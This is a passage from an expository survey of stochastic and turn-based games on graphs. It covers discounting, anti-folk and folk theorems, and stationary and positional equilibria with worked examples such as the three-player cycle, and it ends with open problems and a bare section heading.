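where $r_i(k)$ is the stage payoff that player $i$ gets from the move that follows $k$ earlier ones. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so a player who gets 2 after every move has a payoff of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on.

A chance node after each move can replace the discount factor. With probability 0.1 the game ends at a terminal where both players receive the current stage payoff, and with probability 0.9 the token moves to the next player. The players receive no other payoffs. The new graph has the four player vertices, eight chance nodes (one for each move in the table) and three terminals, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 to both players.

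The game stops after the first move with probability 0.1, after the second with probability $0.9 \cdot 0.1$, and after move $k+1$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. These draws do not depend on where the players stand, and for as long as the game lasts the players see the same moves as in the original version. If they use the same strategies in both, the expected payoff with chance nodes is therefore

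$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}[r_i(k)] \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_i(k)\Big],$$

which is the discounted payoff. Infinite play has probability 0 and adds nothing. If the game instead paid every stage payoff along the way, the expected total would be the discounted sum without the factor $1-\gamma$, which is ten times as large here.

A discount factor can therefore mean either that a delayed payoff is worth less or that the interaction may end before the payoff arrives. *Autocratic strategies for alternating games* (2016) mentions both interpretations. The second requires all players to have the same discount factor. If one player's is 0.9 and another's is 0.8, no single probability of stopping fits both.

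### Why B for ever fails when players take turns

Suppose both players always choose B, whatever has happened before. If the token starts at 1B, both get 1 after every move. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the other player would never follow a move to A. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1).

They are not subgame-perfect, though. Suppose player 2 departs from the plan and stands at A, so that player 1 has to move from 1A. If player 1 chooses B as planned, the players stand apart for one move and then meet at B for good, which is worth $0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.9$. But player 1 could match player 2 at A once and return to B on the next turn. Player 2 goes back to B in between, so the stage payoffs are 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which is worth

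$$0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.09 \cdot 0 + 0.81 \cdot 1 = 1.01.$$

For a general discount factor, matching once gains $2(1-\gamma) + \gamma^2 - \gamma = (1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)$, which is positive for every $\gamma$ below 1.

More elaborate strategies cannot sustain B for ever in a subgame-perfect equilibrium either. Lagunoff and Matsui (*Econometrica*, 1997) prove that sufficiently patient players of such a game end up with the best outcome in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their argument applies to this game as follows. The players have the same stage payoffs, so they always have the same expected payoff. Let $v$ be the greatest lower bound on the payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium after any history in which the player about to move faces A. That player can choose A, which gives 2 at once and leaves the other player facing A, where the payoff is again at least $v$. Every such payoff is therefore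 at least $0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.9v$, so $v \ge 0.2 + 0.9v$ and hence $v \ge 2$. Since no payoff can exceed 2, a player who faces A must always choose A.

A player who faces B can now count on the other player to follow a move to A. Moving to A gives a payoff of 0 for one stage and then 2 for ever, which is worth $0.9 \cdot 2 = 1.8$. Staying at B for ever is worth 1. Staying at B for one move and letting the other player move to A first is worth $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 1.8 = 1.72$. Both players therefore choose A at every vertex in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

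For a discount factor $\gamma$, moving from B to A is worth $2\gamma$, so it is better than staying only if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With a lower discount factor, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for each player to copy the other, and players who start at B never leave. This is why the theorem requires the players to be patient. It covers any finite number of players and any game in which all the players have the same payoffs up to rescaling, provided that only one player can move at a time, possibly in a random order.

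Lagunoff and Matsui note that their proof does not work for long-run averages. A player who cares only about the average gains nothing from one good match, and in this game always choosing B becomes subgame-perfect again.

### Folk theorems for players who take turns

Lagunoff and Matsui call their result an "anti-folk theorem" because the ordinary folk theorem allows patient players a wide range of payoffs. Their result depends on the players having identical interests. If one player punishes the other by refusing to coordinate, both lose the same amount, so threats are ineffective.

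When interests differ even slightly, threats work again. Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proves a folk theorem for games in which not everyone can move in every round, under two conditions:

- No two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one cannot turn one player's payoffs into the other's by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.
- There is a limit on how many rounds can pass before every player has had a chance to move.

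Under these conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give sufficiently patient players any average of the outcomes in the payoff table, provided that each player gets more than the others can force on them in a single round. Yoon assumes that players can observe each other's randomisation. Unlike in a game with simultaneous moves, a player who breaks the plan may get to move again before all the others have switched to the punishment, so Yoon's strategies punish repeated offences for longer.

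The coordination game meets the second condition but not the first. Suppose player 2's stage payoff when both stand at B is 1.01 instead of 1. Then no rescaling turns one player's payoffs into the other's, so Yoon's theorem applies. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium keeps both players at B for ever. Lagunoff and Matsui already knew that their result was exceptional in this way. They cite Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem for stochastic games, which covers two-player alternating games if the possible payoff pairs fill a two-dimensional region. When both players have the same payoffs, the pairs lie on a line, so Dutta's theorem doesn't apply.

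How patient the players must be depends on the game. Lagunoff and Matsui also study games in which two players agree on the best outcome but may disagree about the others. In these games, very patient players can sustain many payoffs, while very impatient players stay at any outcome where leaving would immediately lower the payoff of the player who leaves. Some games also have an intermediate range of discount factors for which the best outcome is again the only one the players can sustain. Such a range exists, for example, if the second-highest payoff lies less than 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

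Wen (2002), in *Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves*, and Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, connect the uniqueness result with the folk theorems. Both calculate a lower bound on each player's equilibrium payoff that takes the order of moves into account. To calculate a player's bound, Yoon assumes that anyone with equivalent payoffs acts in that player's interest. For the coordination game with pure choices, the bound is 1 if the players move simultaneously and 2 if they take turns. Since 2 is also the highest possible payoff, it is the only equilibrium payoff for patient players who take turns.

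Two other changes to the rules can reduce the number of equilibria. In *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games*, Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) let two players revise their choices at separate times before a deadline. If one outcome is best for both, it is the only equilibrium outcome. In *Asynchronous games with transfers*, Dutta and Siconolfi (2019) let players promise each other payments one period ahead. With a finite horizon, the game has a unique equilibrium, which maximises the players' total payoff. With an infinite horizon, there can be several equilibria if strategies may depend on the whole record of payments.

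### What changes when everyone moves at once

In Shapley's model, all players move simultaneously at every position. An ordinary repeated game is the simplest case, with one position that play returns to after every round. Because its players move simultaneously, it is not a perfect-information game.

If both players instead choose simultaneously in every round of the coordination game, always choosing B is subgame-perfect for every discount factor. After any history, a player who switches to A for one round gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't affect later play. The calculation that gave 1.01 no longer applies, because no player ever chooses while the other is already committed to A. The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3 in every round and either choice gives an expected stage payoff of 2/3.

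Forcing the players to take turns can therefore remove equilibria, including those in which both players are stuck with a bad convention because neither can show on their own that they are ready to leave it. It also means that neither player has to guess what the other is doing at the same moment, as matching pennies showed.

Perfect information makes the theory simpler. Hansen and Nie recall Shapley's observation that both players have optimal positional strategies in a two-player zero-sum discounted game with perfect information. If the players move simultaneously, they may have to randomise. The difference is greater for long-run average payoffs. In Gillette's Big Match, a small game with simultaneous moves, one player has no good stationary strategy and has to take the history into account.

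Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, finds a similar contrast when the players' time preferences are uncertain. Neyman looks for a single strategy that is nearly optimal for a range of similar preferences. For two players with opposed interests and perfect information, this strategy need only depend on the current position and the time. When the players move simultaneously, it may also have to depend on the history, so that a player can compensate for past events that favoured some of the possible preferences over others.

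Turns also make it easier to catch and punish deviators, as the existence proof with threats showed. With simultaneous moves, Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, need a separate theorem to identify who has deviated. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* points out that punishers who have to randomise also have no shared source of randomness with which to coordinate. The same paper mentions the practical problem that the table of possible moves at a vertex grows exponentially with the number of players who have a choice there. With two actions each, ten players need 1,024 entries, while a single owner needs two.

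### Discounted games always have a stationary equilibrium

For every discount factor, a stochastic game with finitely many players, positions and actions has stationary strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every starting position. Fink and Takahashi each published a proof in 1964 that covers simultaneous moves as well as turn-taking.

For games with turns, Hansen and Nie describe the equilibria as fixed points. Start with a guess that consists of a stationary strategy for each player and a value $v^i_l$ for each player $i$ at each vertex $l$. To player $i$, the worth of action $a$ at vertex $k$ is then

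$$w^i_{ka} = (1-\gamma)\, r^i_{ka} + \gamma \sum_{l} p^{kl}_a\, v^i_l,$$

where $r^i_{ka}$ is the stage payoff and $p^{kl}_a$ is the probability that the action leads to vertex $l$. (Hansen and Nie leave out the factor $1-\gamma$ at this step, which only changes the scale.) Now revise the guess. The owner's new value at $k$ is the highest $w$ among the owner's actions. Every other player's new value is the average of their $w$ under the owner's current strategy. The owner's new strategy may be any mixture of the owner's best actions. A guess that can remain the same under this revision is a stationary equilibrium.

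Such a guess exists by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Lagunoff and Matsui also use for alternating games. The theorem requires the set of best mixtures to vary continuously with the guess. Discounting ensures this by removing the kind of jump in payoffs that occurred in the game with the coin.

### A discounted game that needs randomisation

Taking turns does not mean that the equilibrium can be positional. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, show this with a game that has two vertices, no chance nodes and a discount factor of 3/4. At each vertex, the owner can keep the token or send it to the other player:

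| Vertex | Who moves | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | token stays, stage payoffs (1, 0) | token to 2, stage payoffs (0, 3) |
| 2 | player 2 | token stays, stage payoffs (3, 1) | token to 1, stage payoffs (0, 0) |

Each player has two positional strategies, which makes four combinations. The next table gives player 1's payoff when the token starts at vertex 1 and player 2's payoff when it starts at vertex 2:

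| | Player 2 sends | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sends | (0, 9/7) | (9/4, 1) |
| Player 1 keeps | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

If both send, for instance, player 2's stage payoffs from vertex 2 are 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which is worth 9/7 after discounting, while keeping would give player 2 only 1. But if player 2 sends, player 1 does better to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 does better to keep too. If player 2 keeps, player 1 does better to send, and then player 2 does better to send again, so at least one player always gains by changing.

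This rules out positional strategies that form an equilibrium from both vertices, but they do exist for a single starting vertex. If the token starts at vertex 1, player 1 can keep it for ever while player 2 plans to send it. Player 2 gets nothing but never moves, so cannot do better by changing strategy. The same strategies are not an equilibrium from vertex 2, because player 2 would do better by keeping the token.

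By the theorem of Fink and Takahashi, some stationary equilibrium must work from both vertices, so it has to be random. One can find it by making each player indifferent. If player 1 keeps for ever, the payoff from vertex 1 is 1. Sending pays 0 now, so it is equally good only if vertex 2 is worth 4/3 to player 1, since $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac43 = 1$. Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 sends. From vertex 2, player 1 then gets

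$$q \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot 1 + (1-q)\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac43\right) = \tfrac74 - q,$$

and this equals 4/3 when $q = 5/12$. For player 2 to be indifferent, vertex 1 must likewise be worth 4/3 to player 2. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, it is worth

$$p\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1\right) + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac43 = 1 + \tfrac{p}{2},$$

so $p = 2/3$. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the game has no other stationary equilibrium. The same calculation for any discount factor above 1/2 gives $p = 1/(2\gamma)$ and $q = (3\gamma - 1)/(4\gamma)$, which both approach 1/2 as the players become more patient.

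Zinkevich and colleagues find it surprising that players must randomise in a game with perfect information. Each player's randomisation keeps the other willing to mix, rather than hiding a move as it does in matching pennies. Player 1's strategy depends on player 2's payoffs, not on player 1's own.

The players can use memory instead of randomness. If the game lasted only a fixed number of moves, it could be solved by backward induction. With one move left, both players would keep. With two left, player 1 would send and player 2 would keep. With three left, both would send, with four left only player 2 would, and with five left both would keep again. The choices cycle through these four combinations however long the game is. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation, called value iteration, cannot find the stationary equilibrium of this game. But it can find a cyclic equilibrium,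 in which the players follow a repeating schedule of stationary strategies and need no threats.

Such games are not very rare. Zinkevich and colleagues generated random two-player turn-based games with two to five vertices and two to ten actions at each vertex. As many as 5% had no positional equilibrium that works from every vertex. Value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games.

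### Existence without discounting

Fink and Takahashi's theorem gives an equilibrium for each discount factor, but the strategies may change with the discount factor. For players who are very patient or care about long-run averages, game theorists look for a stronger result: a single set of strategies that is an epsilon-equilibrium in every sufficiently long game, with nearly the same payoffs in each. Neyman proves that if such strategies exist for every epsilon, players who know each other's time preferences only approximately can also find strategies that are nearly in equilibrium for all preferences in a small range.

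*Perfect information stochastic games and related classes* proved in 1997 that approximate equilibria exist in games with perfect information. For games with simultaneous moves, Mertens and Neyman proved existence for two opposed players in 1981, and Vieille proved it for any two players in 2000. Solan proved it in 1999 for three-player absorbing games, in which play can leave only one position. Neyman describes the general question for finite games as a foundational open problem.

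Existence has since been proved for a few classes of games with more players. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) considers absorbing games that pay nothing until they end and then pay every player a positive amount. Some combinations of actions never end the game. Two of these belong to the same group if you can get from one to the other by changing one player's action at a time, without risking the end of the game. Solan and Vieille prove existence if no group consists of all the combinations that can be formed from a set of actions for each player. With two players and two actions each, for example, the theorem applies if three of the four combinations continue the game and the fourth ends it. From one of the three, the game can end only if both players change their actions together.

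If a mediator can send the players private recommendations during the game, every finite stochastic game has an epsilon-equilibrium in which the players follow them. Flesch and Solan prove this even for arbitrary bounded Borel payoffs. They also show that, without a mediator, every such game has at least one history after which an epsilon-equilibrium exists.

An epsilon-equilibrium from the start may not exist for such payoffs. Simon (2023), in *A Stochastic Game without Approximate Equilibria*, constructs a counterexample whose four players are a mouse, a cat and two dogs. The cat tries to predict what the mouse will do, and either dog can end the game. Simon remarks that all the payoffs can be expressed as long-run averages on a finite set of positions, which would also settle the open question in the negative. But Solan and Vieille (December 2025) and Neyman (July 2026) still treat that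 question as open.

### Where the graph model is standard

The graph model is a natural standard for endless play in which one player moves at a time, but in repeated games in general, players usually choose simultaneously. How much this difference matters varies by field.

Lagunoff and Matsui describe the simultaneous game as the standard model of repeated play in economics, although they question whether it should be. Turns are a better model when investors trade in different time zones, as in New York and Tokyo, or when a firm that has just built a factory may be unable to change it while a competitor decides what to do. But economists who study turn-taking often use a wider framework. In Yoon's framework, any set of players may be able to move in a given round, which includes both turns and simultaneous choice.

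The case for the model is strongest in verification, which checks whether computer systems behave correctly, because many systems act one component at a time and researchers already describe them as graphs. *The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games* (2012) also shows that infinitely repeated games in which players alternate moves are computationally equivalent to mean-payoff games on graphs, for two or more players. Even in verification, though, *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* calls the simultaneous version "a standard model for multi-agent systems" and treats games with turns as a special case.

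Operations researchers use the one-player version, the Markov decision process, in which moving in turn and moving simultaneously are the same. With more players, they differ, and games with perfect information are one of several special classes that are easier to analyse. Neyman lists them beside irreducible games, in which play keeps returning to every position whatever the players do.

Learning theorists also usually start from Shapley's model, which they call a Markov game. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats repeated games and stochastic games as separate standard classes and matches each with a model from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. Learning theorists use turn-based games mainly to test what can go wrong in simple conditions. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich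 and Zhang (2023) show that a stationary equilibrium can be hard to compute even when there are only two players and they take turns. Zinkevich and colleagues use their game to show a limit of a common learning method, which estimates the value of each action and derives a strategy from the estimates. In the equilibrium, both of a player's actions have the same value, so the player cannot tell from the estimates how often to choose each. For every game of this kind, there is another with the same estimates and a different equilibrium.

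## Three players on a cycle, with no stationary equilibrium

Every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, and so does the game with the coin. Without discounting, a game with three players may have none. Ummels presents an example that Jeroen Kuipers and co-authors published in 2009, which resembles an earlier one by Endre Boros and Vladimir Gurvich. Each player owns one vertex on a cycle and can either pass the token to the next player or leave, which ends the game:

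| Vertex | Who moves | Passing leads to | Payoffs if the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | 2 | (1/3, 0, 1) |
| 2 | player 2 | 3 | (1, 1/3, 0) |
| 3 | player 3 | 1 | (0, 1, 1/3) |

A chance node starts play at one of the three vertices, with probability 1/3 each. A player who leaves gets 1/3, the previous player on the cycle gets 1 and the next player gets 0. If everyone passes forever, they all get 0.

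Gurvich and Naumova illustrate such preferences with a story. A grandmother, a mother and a little girl have a chore, and each can do it or ask the next. Each most wants the next person to do it, but the grandmother would rather work than burden the girl, the mother would rather work than burden the grandmother, and the girl would rather work than face her mother's anger. If nobody does the chore, all three are unhappy.

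### Why stationary strategies fail

Let $p_i$ be the probability that player $i$ passes, and suppose that $(p_1, p_2, p_3)$ is a Nash equilibrium. Since play can start at any vertex, each player's choice must be a best response when play starts at that player's vertex. Rotating the players around the cycle leaves the game unchanged, so we can assume that $p_2 \le p_1$ and $p_2 \le p_3$.

1. If $p_2 = 1$, everyone always passes and gets 0. Any player could get 1/3 by leaving, so $p_2 < 1$.
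2. If player 1 always passes, play ends when player 2 or player 3 leaves. Player 2 gets the first chance and is at least as likely to take it. Starting from vertex 1, player 1 therefore gets
$$\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_2p_3} \ \ge\ \frac{1-p_2}{1-p_2^2} \ =\ \frac{1}{1+p_2} \ >\ \frac12.$$
Leaving pays only 1/3, and any chance of leaving pulls the average down towards 1/3. So $p_1 = 1$.
3. If player 3 passes, player 1 passes too, and the token reaches player 2. Player 3 gets 0 if player 2 leaves, and faces the same choice again if player 2 passes. Only leaving at once secures 1/3, so $p_3 = 0$.
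4. Since $p_2 \le p_3$, player 2 also leaves at once and gets 1/3. But player 2 could pass to player 3, who would leave, and get 1. This contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

The proof covers both positional and randomized stationary strategies. It also shows that the game has no stationary epsilon-equilibrium when epsilon is small enough.

The chance node at the start is essential. If play always began at vertex 1, it would be an equilibrium for player 1 to leave and for players 2 and 3 to always pass. Player 1 would get 1/3 and would lose it by passing, and the other two would never move. Gurvich and Naumova note that the same strategies are an equilibrium if play begins at 1 or 3 with equal probability, where player 3 passes to player 1 and gets 1.

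### The probability that would be needed

The indifference calculation that solved the discounted game with two vertices shows what goes wrong here. Let a player who leaves get $r$ instead of 1/3, and suppose that everyone passes with probability $p$. For leaving and passing to be equally good, we need

$$r = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p(1-p)\cdot 0 + p^2 r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The first two terms cover the cases where the next player leaves and where the one after that leaves, and the last term covers the case where the token comes back. With $r = 2/3$, it is a stationary equilibrium for every player to pass with probability 1/2. As $r$ falls, the players have to pass more often. At $r = 1/2$ the formula gives $p = 1$, but then nobody ever leaves and all the payoffs drop to 0. At $r = 1/3$ it gives $p = 2$, which is not a probability.

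Gurvich and Naumova allow the payoffs to differ between players, as long as everyone ranks the outcomes in the same way as the family and dislikes endless play most. For each player $i$, let

$$\mu_i = \frac{(\text{payoff if the next player leaves}) - (\text{payoff if } i \text{ leaves})}{(\text{payoff if } i \text{ leaves}) - (\text{payoff if the previous player leaves})}.$$

A stationary equilibrium from all three vertices exists exactly when $\mu_1\mu_2\mu_3 < 1$. For payoffs of 1, 1/3 and 0, each $\mu_i$ is 2 and the product is 8. (These payoffs make endless play tie with the worst terminal, but the proof above covers that case.)

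### One bit of memory

The players can solve the problem by counting passes. Suppose that every player leaves if the number of passes so far is even and passes if it is odd. The first player to move then leaves at once. Since each player is equally likely to be the one who leaves, the one before or the one after, each has an expected payoff of

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13 + 1 + 0\right) = \tfrac49.$$

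These strategies are also subgame-perfect. There are only two cases to check:

- After an even number of passes, the player to move should leave and get 1/3. If that player passes instead, the next player passes too and the third player leaves. The player who broke the rule is next on the cycle after the one who leaves, and so gets 0.
- After an odd number of passes, the player to move should pass. The next player then leaves, which gives the player who passed 1, the highest payoff in the game.

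The opposite rule, to pass when the number is even and leave when it is odd, works for the same reasons. The first player then passes and the second leaves, and the expected payoffs are again 4/9 each.

Under either rule, the players need to remember only one bit: whether the number of passes so far is even or odd. A player is willing to leave if the next player would pass and the one after would leave. A player is willing to pass if the next would leave. Leaving and passing therefore have to alternate along the cycle, which is impossible with three vertices if each owner always does the same thing. With the bit, there are six combinations of vertex and parity, and passing moves the token through all six in a cycle, so leaving and passing can alternate.

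Randomisation doesn't provide this alternation, because a stationary player leaves with the same probability at every visit. The player before the one most likely to leave therefore always gains by passing. With the bit, the same player can leave with certainty after some histories and pass with certainty after others. Under this rule, a player is punished for passing out of turn and rewarded for passing as planned, even from the same vertex.

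### Two players who need randomisation but not memory

Ummels also gives a two-player game in which randomisation is enough:

| Vertex | Who picks the next edge | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | stop with payoffs (1/4, 0), or move to the coin |
| coin | chance | stop with payoffs (0, 1), or move to 2, with probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | player 2 | stop with payoffs (1, 1/2), or return to 1 |

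A chance node starts play at vertex 1 or vertex 2. No positional strategies form an equilibrium, because in each of the four combinations one player gains by changing:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|
| stops | returns | player 2, from 0 to 1/2 if play starts at 2 |
| stops | stops | player 1, from 1/4 to 1/2 if play starts at 1 |
| goes to the coin | stops | player 2, from 1/2 to 1 if play starts at 2 |
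| goes to the coin | returns | player 1, from 0 to 1/4 if play starts at 1 |

Let each player continue with probability 2/3 and stop with probability 1/3. If vertex 1 is worth 1/4 to player 1, then vertex 2 is worth $\tfrac13\cdot 1 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ to player 1. The coin leads to vertex 2 half the time and otherwise gives player 1 nothing, so going to the coin is worth 1/4 to player 1, the same as stopping. If vertex 2 is worth 1/2 to player 2, then the coin is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac34$ to player 2. Player 1 goes to the coin with probability 2/3, so returning the token is worth $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac12$ to player 2, the same as stopping. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the strategies form a stationary equilibrium. If both starting vertices are equally likely, the expected payoffs are 3/8 for player 1 and 1/2 for player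 2.

As in the discounted game of Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, each player's probability depends on the other's payoffs. The coin gives play a 1/2 chance of ending in every round, so play ends with probability 1 even if both players always continue. Like discounting, this makes the payoffs continuous in the players' probabilities, so the fixed-point argument for discounted games applies. On the three-player cycle, however, play never ends if all the players always pass.

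### When a player likes endless play

Two players can also lack a stationary equilibrium if one of them would like the game never to end. Gurvich and Naumova describe two mechanics who may replace a device in their garage. They take turns, and each can either settle on a particular model or pass the decision to the other:

| How play ends | Payoff to mechanic 1 | Payoff to mechanic 2 |
|---|---|---|
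| mechanic 1 settles | −1 | 2 |
| mechanic 2 settles | −2 | 1 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are one choice that fits the preferences in the story. Mechanic 1 wants to save the money, while mechanic 2 wants a new device. A chance node decides who moves first, and each has a positive probability of being chosen.

If mechanic 2 always passes, mechanic 1 does best to pass forever, but then mechanic 2 would rather settle. If mechanic 2 settles with any positive probability at each turn, mechanic 1 cannot prevent a purchase and does best to settle at once, but then mechanic 2 would rather always pass. Whatever probability mechanic 2 uses, at least one of the two mechanics would do better by changing strategy, so there is no stationary equilibrium.

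Hansen and Raskin (2019) use the same tension in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* to answer a question Piercesare Secchi and William Sudderth asked about games in which every player just wants to keep the token inside a set of safe vertices. Two players take turns choosing to quit or continue. If player 1 quits, both win with probability 1/2, both lose with probability 1/4, and otherwise play goes on. If player 2 quits, the probabilities of winning and losing are swapped. Player 1 wins if play never ends. Each time player 2 continues, player 2 loses at once with probability 1/4, but play goes on for player 1.

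Here, too, one shared bit of memory is enough for an equilibrium. The bit records whether player 2 has already lost. In one equilibrium, player 1 always quits, and player 2 continues until losing and then always quits. By then player 2 has nothing left to gain or lose, and quitting keeps player 1 from trying to make play go on forever. Player 1 wins with probability 43/65 and player 2 with probability 8/13.

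Unlike the three-player cycle, this game has stationary epsilon-equilibria. For example, player 1 can always quit while player 2 quits with a very small probability. That probability is enough to make endless play impossible, and it lowers player 2's payoff very little.

### A game without chance nodes

All the examples so far have a chance node. The three-player game that Boros and colleagues found in 2016 has none, and still has no stationary equilibrium. An earlier game by Gurvich and Vladimir Oudalov, with four players and five terminals, had ruled out only positional equilibria. The new game always starts at a:

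| Vertex | Who moves | Where the edges lead |
|---|---|---|
| a | player 1 | b or d |
| b | player 2 | t₁ or c |
| c | player 2 | t₂ or d |
| d | player 3 | t₃ or c |

The payoffs can be (−1, 2, 0) at t₁, (0, 1, −2) at t₂ and (−2, 3, −1) at t₃, with 0 for every player if play never ends. The loop between c and d is the mechanics' game again, with player 3 as the player who would like to go on forever. Player 1, rather than a chance node, decides where the token enters the loop.

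Boros and colleagues split their proof into six cases, but for these payoffs three are enough. Suppose that some stationary strategies form an equilibrium.

- **Player 3 sometimes leaves at d.** Player 2 can get 3, the highest possible payoff, by always moving towards d. Play must therefore end at t₃ with probability 1. If player 2 always moved from c to d, player 3 would do better to return the token forever. So player 2 sometimes leaves at c, which means that the token must never reach c. Player 1 then has to move straight to d, where player 3 leaves at once, and player 1 gets −2. By moving to b, player 1 would have some chance of ending at t₁ or t₂ instead, both of which are better.
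- **Player 3 never leaves at d, but player 2 sometimes leaves at c.** Any token that enters the loop ends at t₂. If player 1 ever moves to d, player 3 gets −2 there and would rather leave for −1. So player 1 always moves to b. Player 2 then prefers t₁, which pays 2, to t₂, which pays 1. But player 1 gets −1 at t₁ and could get 0 by moving to d.
- **Neither ever leaves the loop.** Player 1 avoids t₁ by moving to d, or relies on player 2 to move from b to c. Either way, the token enters the loop for good. Player 2 gets 0 and would rather leave at c for 1.

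With memory, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 moves to b and player 2 ends the game at t₁. If player 1 moves to d instead, player 3 leaves, which gives player 1 only −2. If player 2 moves to c and then d, player 3 returns the token every time, so player 2 can get at most 1. Player 3's action at d must therefore depend on whether the token came from a or c, which is impossible with a stationary strategy.

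Hansen and Sølvsten use this game and the three-player cycle as building blocks to prove that it is hard to decide whether a given game has a stationary equilibrium. In *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) show that with five players, a stationary equilibrium that must also meet payoff demands may need extremely small probabilities.

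### Conditions that guarantee a positional equilibrium

A two-player game with no chance nodes always has a positional equilibrium from a fixed starting vertex, however the players rank endless play. The proof reduces the problem to games in which every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. Boros and colleagues point out that this reduction fails for three players.

In 2025, Boros and colleagues proved two theorems that guarantee a positional equilibrium for any number of players. Both concern games with no chance nodes and a fixed starting vertex. The first is the theorem on play-once games mentioned earlier. Since each player owns one vertex, a deviation by one player changes only one edge. One can assume that every player has an edge to another non-terminal vertex and at most one edge to a terminal. Call a player tempted if that edge leads to a terminal the player prefers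 to endless play. There are two cases:

- If the token can reach a cycle without passing a tempted player, the players send it there and plan never to enter a terminal. Anyone on the route who ends the game gets an outcome they like less than endless play.
- Otherwise, one deletes just enough of the tempted players' edges to break the cycles that pass through them, and solves the resulting graph by backward induction. Players off the chosen path send the token to the same terminal if they can. A tempted player who uses a deleted edge sends the token round a cycle forever, which is worse for that player than ending the game. (Some cycles may contain no tempted player but be reachable only through one. The players there keep the token circling, so moving to them doesn't help a tempted player either.)

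The second theorem allows players to own any number of vertices. It guarantees a positional equilibrium if there are at most three terminals and every player prefers every terminal to endless play. If the token can reach a terminal, some equilibrium leads to one.

The proof considers a smallest possible counterexample with three terminals. No edge can lead straight to its owner's favourite terminal, because making that move compulsory would give a smaller counterexample. Nor can an edge lead straight to its owner's least favourite terminal, because deleting it would do the same. Every edge into a terminal must therefore lead to its owner's second choice. The proof makes one of these edges compulsory by deleting the other edges from its starting vertex. The smaller game has an equilibrium that ends in a terminal. If that terminal is the owner's second choice, the strategies can be arranged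 so that nobody moves to any other terminal, and the owner has no direct edge to the favourite. Otherwise, either the terminal is the owner's favourite or the owner cannot affect the result by changing moves at that vertex. Restoring the deleted edges therefore helps nobody, so the original game also has an equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument no longer works with four terminals, because an edge could lead to the owner's second or third choice. Boros and Rand (2009) had already announced the three-terminal result in *Terminal games with 3 terminals have proper Nash equilibria*, but the 2016 paper reported that an earlier proof was flawed.

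The three-player cycle shows how much both theorems depend on the absence of chance. Each player owns one vertex, there are three terminals, and no player prefers endless play to any terminal. With one chance node, which the token visits only once, the game has no stationary equilibrium, even in randomized strategies.

### What remains open

For games without chance nodes, the main open question is whether a positional equilibrium always exists when there are at least three players and at least four terminals, every player prefers any terminal to endless play, and at least one player owns several vertices. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that a counterexample exists, but in 2025 Boros and Gurvich, with Kazuhisa Makino, conjectured the opposite.

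One could use a counterexample to build a game in which positional equilibria exist but all lead to endless play, even though every player likes that outcome least. A positive answer would also settle the question for random stationary strategies.

A stronger conjecture, which Gurvich calls "Catch 22", is that a game without chance nodes can lack a positional equilibrium only if at least two players each prefer endless play to two or more terminals. The 2016 game only just meets this condition. Player 1 prefers endless play to t₁ and t₃, and player 3 prefers it to t₂ and t₃.

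Hansen and Raskin asked an easier, related question in 2019, which was whether a three-player game without chance nodes always has a stationary equilibrium if some players want to reach a set of vertices and others want to stay inside one. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe proved in 2026 that it does, for any number of players.

A game with chance nodes need not have a stationary equilibrium. The three-player cycle is a counterexample for three or more players, even when no reward is negative, and the mechanics' game is one for two players when rewards may be negative. The remaining case is a game with two players, chance nodes and non-negative terminal rewards. Ummels in 2010 and Hansen and Raskin in 2019 listed the existence of a stationary equilibrium in such games as open. No work up to December 2026 appears to have settled this question or the one about four terminals.

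## Two players and a loop, with no subgame-perfect equilibrium

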